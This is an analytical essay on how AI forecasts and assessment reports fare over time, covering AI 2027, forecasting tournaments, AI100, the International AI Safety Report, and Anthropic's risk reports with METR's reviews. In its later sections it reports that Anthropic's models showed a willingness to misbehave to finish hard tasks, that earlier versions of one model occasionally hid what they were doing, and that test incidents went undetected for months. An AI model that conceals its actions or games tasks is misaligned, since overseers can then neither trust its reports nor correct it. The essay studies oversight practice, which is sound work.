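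Tadepalli also objects that METR's study covers only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that such automation may come soon. They doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, and the study provides no evidence about it. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the first step and still have no reason to change their forecast of the second.

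A few months of scoring can catch specific errors, such as those in the graph and the SWE-bench forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the scenario as a whole is right. In February, AI's speed-up of AI research was one of the measures on which reality lagged behind the scenario. By November, the authors calculated that a closely related measure was five months ahead of the scenario. Neither the 15 early predictions nor the agreement between three methods had indicated that this would happen.

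The pace multiplier is also weak because it assumes that progress will continue at a constant fraction of the predicted speed, whereas the main claim of AI 2027 is that progress will speed up once AI does the research. A very fast 2027 could still follow a slow 2025, and a long stall could follow a 2025 that was exactly on schedule.

How accurate the scenario looks also depends on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, AI 2027 projected a time horizon more than 110 times the one each company found in its own work. Yet a few months earlier, the scenario's model had been almost exactly on pace on METR's test tasks. The two results are compatible because tidy test tasks are easier for AI than real research. A forecast of test results can be right even if those results don't represent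 real work, so whether they do should be a separate claim.

Some of the group's forecasts will be easier to judge than others. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will count against him. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so unless the Automated Coder arrives before June 2027, the outcome can't fall outside his range for decades.

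### A tournament with 38 answers

Self-graded forecasts come from a few people with strong views. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022 to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI then achieved:

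| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to one if the four questions were independent. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

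Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. The questions about climate technology help to explain why the experts' lead on AI didn't carry over to the full set, because both groups were too optimistic on these questions and experts were more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

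In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Someone who saw only the AI results might have concluded that experts are better than superforecasters at forecasting technology in general.

Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was only weakly better than predicting no change and didn't beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Still, an expert panel whose forecast departs from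 the trend needs to explain why.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on existential risk to trust. If accurate short-term forecasters had been consistently more worried, or less, that would have been some evidence about risks for which forecasts can't be scored. The correlations between accuracy and concern were all close to zero, but this may only be because 38 questions on such varied subjects gave too rough a measure of accuracy. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

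### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute also surveys the public for comparison. Each round, or *wave*, usually has its own subject. For example, the ninth dealt with risks such as cybercrime, and the tenth with health and wealth, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

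Asking about new subjects makes a panel useful to more readers but leaves few forecasts that can be compared over time. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from wave one. Participants forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both waves, so a change in membership can't explain the difference between the two sets of forecasts.

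Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These figures show how opinion changed among the same people, but they aren't evidence of accuracy, because the question can't be resolved until 2040.

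The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't published an accuracy score for the panel, but one of the panel's short-term forecasts has already proved too low. In the fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. The size of the 2026 error is uncertain, though. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 earned its score by solving five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

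In the eighth wave, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

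Extending the trend would have given a much higher forecast than the experts' 3.4 hours. METR's January revision had put the doubling time of 50% horizons since 2023 at 131 days. If 80% horizons grew at the same rate, 1.5 hours on 20 April would become about 5.8 hours by 31 December. The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the rate METR had published in March 2025. They may have expected a slowdown or still been relying on the older figure. The institute could find out from the written reasons the panel collects with its forecasts.

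Some of the panel's questions are resolved by the panel's own later opinions. In the eighth wave, panellists were asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. This question has a clear procedure for resolving it, but the answers forecast the panel's opinions rather than whether AGI will exist. The institute had reported answers to a similar first-wave question as probabilities of the outcome itself, and it corrected the wording after readers objected.

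Short summaries can also mislead by leaving out forecasters' caveats. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than experts or the public expected. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post omitted a passage from the full report, in which many of the same superforecasters argued that an AI win would mean little because the human score dates from 2024 and developers can try again every two weeks. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it quotes the missing passage. The omission made the forecast sound more important than many of the forecasters thought it was.

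### The same question a year later

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences when AI will reach certain milestones, using largely the same wording each time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

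Both surveys used the same wording, so a change in the questions can't explain these shifts. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, which gave respondents an obvious reason to change their minds. Nobody can yet say whether the change made their forecasts more accurate, because neither milestone has been reached and neither median date has passed.

Question wording has a large effect on the forecast dates. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, yet respondents' date for full automation was 69 years later than their date for such a machine. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents had been told to consider what was feasible, not what firms would adopt. Even for a single milestone, the form of the question can change the forecast by 10 to 15 years. People tend to give later forecasts when asked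 for the probability within a given number of years than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches a given level.

The form of the question has an effect as large as the 13-year shift between the surveys. If AI Impacts had changed the form of its questions in 2023, nobody could have told whether the researchers had changed their minds. An assessment that quotes "2047" as what AI researchers expect should therefore print the question beside it, and ideally the answer to the other form as well.

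### Errors in both directions

It's tempting to conclude from the tournament and the panel that everyone underestimates AI. The other results don't support this:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | It happened | Too slow |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
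| AI 2027, $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| AI 2027, leading company's revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

The same forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another within one year. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a separate forecasting survey for 2025 whose respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. If the survey's organisers had learned from the tournament to raise every benchmark forecast by a tenth, they would have predicted about 97% for SWE-bench and more than doubled the error.

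Corrections have to apply to particular kinds of claims. Forecast errors may depend on where a score starts. SWE-bench scores had already reached 72% when AI 2027 made its forecast, while LiveCodeBench Pro scores were near the bottom of the scale. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so people who expect roughly steady gains will guess too high near the top and too low where the curve is about to steepen. Two benchmarks aren't enough to establish this pattern, but an assessment could test it by forecasting on a capability scale that links different benchmarks, as well as in percentages.

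Revisions provide another check, even on questions that nobody can resolve for years. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year already has a reason to raise it now, so if she uses the evidence well, her revisions should go up about as often as down. A long run in one direction suggests that she reacts too slowly to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in each of its three updates in 2026. Three updates are too few to prove anything, but if the next three also move the dates earlier, the project should investigate why it keeps revising too little.

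## What successive AI reports say about their predecessors

Benaich and the AI Futures Project grade their own past predictions. Large expert panels rarely make predictions that anyone could grade, so the more basic question for them is whether each new edition of their reports identifies which statements in the previous one were wrong.

### How AI100 connects its editions

AI100's standing committee sets the questions and recruits each new study panel to answer them. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that the committee chose the computer scientist Michael Littman to chair the second edition's panel, then worked with him to find the other members. Littman's panel had 17 people. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), Wooldridge's panel for the third edition had 12. Toby Walsh, an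 Australian AI researcher, served on both, so at least one member of the 2026 panel knew what the 2021 panel had meant.

The committee isn't a neutral judge of the old reports, because people who helped shape a report also decide how the next panel should look back at it. Stone chaired the first study panel and later the committee that commissioned the second report. Littman's panel, which wrote the second report, thanked the committee for detailed comments on everything from tone to choice of words. The IPCC's procedure for disputed errors at least brings in outside experts as its last step.

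The first edition had no standing questions. AI100 explains in the preface to the second that the committee added them so that later panels could answer them too, and cites Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. The second set of answers came only in November 2026. The 12 questions cover topics such as the most important advances in AI, its most pressing dangers and the prospects for more general systems. For one question, panels provide pictures that reflect important progress.

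None of the 12 questions covers what the previous panel expected and whether it happened. A panel could answer them all in full, and describe five years of change, without mentioning a mistake in the last report. In AI100's founding description, each panel's task is likewise to review AI's progress since the last report, not the report itself. The committee went further in 2021 by asking Littman's panel to reflect on the first edition and indicate what had changed. The panel responded with an appendix annotating the 2016 text.

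AI100 had aims besides accuracy. Grosz and Stone wrote that the first panel wanted its report to start conversations about how society might shape and share AI, which a report can do well even if its dates are wrong.

AI100 has been better at explaining changes of framing. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that some critics thought the first report didn't include enough different perspectives. The committee responded by adding members with expertise in ethics and the social sciences. It then chose two workshops from more than 100 proposals, one on AI predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other on AI in caring for people. The 2021 edition devoted an extra question to each workshop and covered the whole world rather than just North American cities. The preface describes all these changes and the reasons for them.

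The third edition also combines the 12 standing questions with two "deep dives", according to Stanford HAI. This is a sensible way to add new subjects without losing the old comparisons. The standing questions come from a charge that the committee defined in the summer of 2019, well before chatbots became popular, but they are still fairly relevant. One is whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run. The main alternative is to give a general learning method more data and computing power, which is how developers made most of the advances of the following years.

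### Four old statements and their outcomes

The 2016 and 2021 editions contain some statements definite enough to compare with later events:

| Statement | What happened | What a later panel wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: self-driving transport "will soon be commonplace" | Driverless taxis operate in some cities | 2021: predicted rapid progress "failed to materialize" |
| 2016: machines with their own lasting goals are unlikely in the near future | AI agents carry out long tasks with less supervision, usually for goals that people set | 2026: risks once seen as science fiction are emerging |
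| 2021: independent mathematical discovery remains an open challenge | AI is transforming mathematics | 2026: people had believed that mathematics was beyond AI's reach |
| 2021: AI will probably stay very far from human abilities unless it is more closely tied to the physical world | AI matches top students in mathematics contests but still fails some simple tasks | 2026: few people predicted today's AI |

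The 2016 panel made its forecast about self-driving transport without hedging, and the milder "may" comes from Grosz and Stone's summary two years later. The 2021 panel plainly admitted that a forecast had failed but didn't mention who had made it. Many companies and journalists had been just as optimistic, so someone reading the summary wouldn't learn that AI100's own first report had been too. Driverless transport did arrive later, but on a modest scale that would be hard to call commonplace. The 2025 AI Index put one operator, Waymo, at more than 150,000 driverless rides a week.

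The statement about goals is harder to judge. The 2016 panel wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that nobody was likely to soon. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report found substantial progress on agents that carry out longer, multi-step tasks with less human oversight. One could defend the panel's statement because these agents mostly work towards goals that people give them, or argue that software pursuing a goal for hours without supervision is close to what people had been worried about. The answer depends on the meaning of "self-sustaining", which the panel's statement didn't define.

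Wooldridge's panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, in a list of 12 takeaways that Smith reproduces. The panel didn't say who had seen them that way, but AI100 leaders Grosz and Stone had at least come close. In 2018 they used the words "science fiction" for general-purpose AI, the source of most of the new risks.

The vague wording about mathematics is unfair to the earlier panel. Wooldridge's 2026 panel listed mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields "believed to be beyond" AI's reach. But Littman's 2021 panel had included independent mathematical discovery in its answer to a question about the most *inspiring* open challenges, and people don't usually call a challenge inspiring if they think it is hopeless. If the 2026 panel had quoted the 2021 text, readers could have seen that its statement about mathematics was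 accurate when written.

The 2021 statement about human abilities has held up worst. Littman's panel identified the right technology, describing the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, as the "go-to approach" for processing language. But the panel expected AI to remain far from human abilities without a closer connection to the physical world. Language models then improved enormously, mainly through more data and computing power. The statement could still be defended if "human abilities" means all of them, including the simple tasks that leading systems fail.

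Most of the other sentences in the 2021 summary were true, so someone who checked them one at a time would give the summary a good score and miss its larger fault. It gave too little weight to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. It mentioned chatbots as one application of language models, in a survey that also covered face recognition, video-call backgrounds, fraud detection and recommendations. Five years later, Stanford HAI described generative AI as a technology that a substantial share of the world's population uses daily.

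### Does the 2026 panel name its predecessors' errors?

The panel doesn't identify any statement from 2016 or 2021 as wrong in its 12 takeaways. It comes closest in the last one, where it writes that few people predicted where AI would be today, "even five years ago". This remark presumably covers the 2021 panel, but it could be about anyone.

Smith reports that the panel did compare developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. According to Stanford HAI's description of his talk, Wooldridge ended by revisiting the 2021 predictions and asking why insiders had underestimated scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power. But officials and journalists in a hurry mostly read the main findings, which describe how AI has changed rather than what AI100 got wrong.

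"Few people predicted" also isn't an explanation. If a few people did, a panel that wants to forecast better should find out what evidence they used. The panel would have to be careful, because some of these people may predict rapid progress every year and have been right only this time.

Some of the panel's expectations will be easier to check than others. It wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much, but the 2031 panel won't be able to score this because nobody measures surprise. The first takeaway is a bolder claim that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power. Constantin reports that the panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. The next panel should check this takeaway first, since insiders underestimated scaling last time. It could start with how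 large developers' largest models were in 2030 and how much computing power developers used for them.

Wooldridge's panel also warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". This candid warning applies equally to every page, so it doesn't help readers decide which statements to distrust.

### A forecast that falls due this month

The International AI Safety Report has existed for less time, but its May 2024 version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), contains a forecast with numbers and a date. It projected that, if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the models that used the most in 2023, and would use that power 3 to 20 times more efficiently.

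The forecast ranges from an effective increase of 120 times, the product of the two low figures, to 2,000 times, the product of the two high ones. The forecast increase in computing power alone is equivalent to growth of 3.4 to 4.6 times a year for three years.

The phrase "if recent trends continue" makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong. The main trend is the growth of computing power, so the forecast mostly compounds a past growth rate over three years. If computing power increased only 20 times, the forecast still wouldn't be wrong, because the trend wouldn't have continued. A forecast conditional on something else, such as investment in data centres, could have turned out wrong.

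The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the deadline but put the increase at roughly 100 times, the top of the old range. The next edition could score both predictions. It would need outside estimates, because developers increasingly keep such figures secret, and a rule for whether a model counts when its training ends or when it is released.

The result would also help test AI100's claim about scaling. If computing power for the largest models was still growing about fourfold a year at the end of 2026, a shortage of computing power hadn't yet slowed developers much. If growth had fallen to, say, twofold, the claim by Wooldridge's panel would have better support.

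### What counts as scaling?

The forecast could also come true but miss the source of much of the progress. The May 2024 report used "scaling" to mean increasing the resources that developers use for training. The January 2025 report added a "new type of scaling", *inference scaling*, which lets a trained model use more computation on each problem. The 2026 edition attributed improvements increasingly to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

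The January 2025 report presented inference scaling as an addition to its forecast, since it could lead developers to use even more computing power overall. The report could fairly have added that the computing power used for training, which it had forecast, had become a less complete guide to progress.

AI100 describes the same shift as a move away from scaling. Its 2026 panel wrote that the "scaling paradigm" is running into constraints and that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and computation at the time of use. The experts disagree largely about whether computation after training counts as scaling, but a minister who read both reports might think they disagree about the facts. Each series would need to define "scaling" and either keep the definition or tell readers when it changes.

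The interim report described a dispute over whether more resources and refinements of existing techniques would be enough for rapid progress and would fix faults such as factual errors, or whether this would take new research breakthroughs. Progress since then has been rapid, and leading systems are still unreliable at some simple tasks, which seems to give each side partial support. But the report hadn't specified whether something like inference scaling would count as a refinement or a breakthrough, so people on both sides can say that events proved them right.

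### "Largely consistent" with the last edition

Both full editions summarize developments since the previous report. The January 2025 edition reports that, since May 2024, AI had reached expert level on some scientific and programming tests and that companies were working hard on agents. This summary is useful, but it doesn't assess how well the May 2024 version had anticipated these developments.

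The 2026 edition comes closer to grading its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues write that developments since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress trajectories in the earlier edition. They note that AI systems became more capable, cheaper and more widely used, and that agents could handle longer tasks. Many developers had adopted inference scaling, and companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

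These developments point in the direction the January 2025 edition described, but that edition was hard to contradict. It reported that experts variously thought progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and almost any year would fit one of those. The announcements are evidence of what companies intend to build, not yet of how much computing power they have used. "Largely" implies exceptions, but the passage doesn't list any. Anyone trying to improve the next edition would learn more from a page about those exceptions than from the overall verdict.

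It's also unclear whether the pace surprised the writers. In October 2025, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on the first update, makes the same point in its title. But someone who correctly expected very rapid change would also find a yearly report too slow. Without a numerical forecast from January 2025, readers can't tell whether the writers expected this pace.

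The choice of starting date can also change how fast progress looks. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues compared the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, about 26% in August 2025, with scores under 5% for models from early 2024. Transformer reported a similar rise from about 5% at the beginning of 2025. The increase takes about a year and a half in the first comparison and about eight months in the second. A comparison with the previous edition should start from the best score available when that edition closed.

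The 2026 edition handles one comparison better, giving the old and new figures on the same measure so that readers don't have to combine two reports. It says that agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures look like time horizons of the kind METR publishes, but METR released its first ones in March 2025, so the older figure is probably a later estimate that readers of the January 2025 edition hadn't seen. The comparison shows how much AI improved, but it doesn't test what the writers had expected.

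### Updates between editions

The International AI Safety Report published two key updates in 2025, so readers spent less time relying on old information. The October update dealt mainly with capabilities and what they meant for risk. The November update covered developments in safeguards and risk management since January. It described better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but warned that nobody can be sure how well many of these measures prevent harm.

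An update can add new findings without identifying the earlier statements they replace. Suppose an official based a policy on the January 2025 edition's account of what agents can do. She would learn from the October update that agents have improved, but she would still have to work out which of the sentences she relied on are out of date and whether any were wrong from the start. Linking each new finding to the sentence it replaces would save her this work.

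The reports explain their changes of scope more clearly, including why the 2026 edition is narrower. Both full editions cover what AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and both sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so readers can match most of the old chapters with new ones.

The January 2025 report also repeated a limit of scope from the May 2024 report, stating that it did not discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. Their forecast of computing power therefore did not account for the possible effects of new laws. This resembles the US energy agency's assumption that laws would stay the same, which biased its projections for wind and solar. A reviewer who finds that the computing forecast was wrong should check whether new laws, such as restrictions on chip exports, contributed to the error.

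### The UN panel's first test comes in 2027

The UN panel has published only its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, so its full report in 2027 will be the first chance to see how it treats its earlier statements. The panel must report every year, but the IPCC's record shows that repeated reporting doesn't by itself ensure that a panel reviews what it said before.

The UN panel, unlike AI100's, will have largely the same members for its next report, so they will be judging their own work. They'll know what they meant by each sentence, which a new panel has to guess. But they'll also be prone to hindsight bias and have reputations to protect.

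The word "preliminary" could make it easier to change a claim without admitting an error, because people expect a final version to differ from a draft. The International AI Safety Report changed its forecast between its earlier and final versions, from 40 to 100 times as much computing power to roughly 100 times. Such a change might reflect new data, a mistake or a different judgment, and readers need to know which. If the UN panel changes its conclusions in 2027, it should explain why.

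The UN panel could also check claims on subjects that another series has stopped covering. If its 2027 report covers copyright, privacy and the other subjects that Bengio and colleagues dropped in 2026, the panel will have the experts to check the January 2025 edition's claims about them. Otherwise, those claims may go unchecked even though both bodies still publish every year.

| Series | Repeats its questions? | Scores its forecasts? | Logs corrections? | Explains changes of framing? |
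|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Yes, 12 standing questions since 2021 | Discusses some old predictions, without numerical scores | The 2021 edition has annotations on the 2016 report | Yes, in the 2021 preface |
| International AI Safety Report | Covers the same broad topics, without fixed wording | Gives one general verdict, "largely" consistent | Updates add new developments without linking them to old claims | Yes, the 2026 edition gives reasons for its narrower scope |
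| UN scientific panel | Only one edition so far | First opportunity in 2027 | First opportunity to review an earlier edition in 2027 | First opportunity in 2027 |

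## AI developers' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Expert panels rely mostly on what AI companies choose to make public. The companies draw on much better information when they report on their own models, but they also have more reason than the panels to make the findings look reassuring.

Most of these reports accompany a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs *system cards*, and Google DeepMind publishes model cards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also judge their models against written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework. A company can easily correct a card. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 records that the company changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" six days after publication. But the next card describes a different model, so nothing in particular prompts the company to check whether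 the last card's judgements held up.

Anthropic's *Risk Reports* are closer to an assessment series, because each one covers the company's models together. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The second report came out in August.

### A February rating corrected in August

In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic chemical and biological weapons risk from its models as very low. In August, it retroactively raised that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains what had gone wrong.

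Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation without going back to the raw transcripts.

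Anthropic later had one of its models check every message that people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A reviewer who judged the February rating only by what happened would therefore not have changed it. Anthropic changed it because the company had been wrong about its own safeguards. Looking for such errors is a sensible way to check a rating for a rare disaster, since several months without one provide very little evidence about whether the risk was low or very low.

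The error in the February report was an omission. Anthropic wrote in August that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so everything it said about the filters could have been accurate. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about, which is a more useful lesson than that one setting needed fixing.

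### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has handled its rating of *misalignment* risk differently. This is the risk that a model takes harmful actions nobody intended and so contributes to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk very low, but not fully negligible, for the models of summer 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 essentially the same rating.

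Anthropic again rated the risk "very low" for the more capable Mythos Preview, but said it was higher than before. The model had shown a willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of it had occasionally hidden what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think this made serious harm much more likely. It relied on tests of the model's behaviour, monitoring inside the company and security controls.

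In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. It raised the rating because it had become less certain of those arguments. By that account, Anthropic never said that its earlier ratings were wrong.

According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, Anthropic told him that the earliest of its own incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incident weakens the argument that Anthropic would soon notice serious misbehaviour, though it doesn't prove the February report wrong, because it happened after that report. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz also objects to this argument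 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but he still accepts "low" as the overall rating.

Readers can't tell how large the step from "very low" to "low" is unless each rating comes with a range of probabilities. The reasoning is easier to check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its misalignment case into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next report could state which of these claims still hold.

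### The right answer from a weak survey

The February report also rated the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development as very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026), the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published a review of this section. METR found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

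METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. If Anthropic had checked only whether its conclusion was right, it might have kept using the same survey.

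METR published two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. It advised readers to use the version that covers the original text. Otherwise, the revisions could have hidden the original errors from readers.

METR had also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely. This became the main disagreement over the next report. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

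The two positions are close, because METR estimated only about a twofold speed-up, and not all of it came from AI. That estimate prompted AI 2027's latest revision. METR also acknowledged that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations. When a measurement is this close to a threshold, the threshold's exact wording can determine whether it has been met.

### Thresholds that move

That wording has changed repeatedly. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) records a decision from 10 February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the new threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one year.

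Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, but they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast. That would cross the threshold on the second reading but not the first. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The August report lists a further update to this threshold.

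The rewritten threshold for biological weapons made a more obvious difference. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to create novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help people trying to create such weapons but didn't meet the new threshold. Those models might well have met the old threshold.

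Anthropic changed the wording to better match the danger it is worried about. Mowshowitz agrees that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also argues that companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it looks harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't count. He would still let companies relax a rule if they had good evidence.

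Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions of its policy, and the August report has a section on changes since February, so readers can see that a threshold has moved. To tell whether the risk has changed too, they would need verdicts under both the old and new wording, much as NAEP gave children both versions of its reading test in the same year.

A company can also make its record look better by relaxing a rule. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy, including finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. This may have improved the tests, but a company working at the same speed would have gone from breaking the rule to following it.

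The largest change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy required a pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

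### What reviewers may see and publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the 2025 pilot, and its access has grown. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors" and set out the terms.

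Two other METR publications show the older terms. METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Review | What reviewers could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
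| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto publication |
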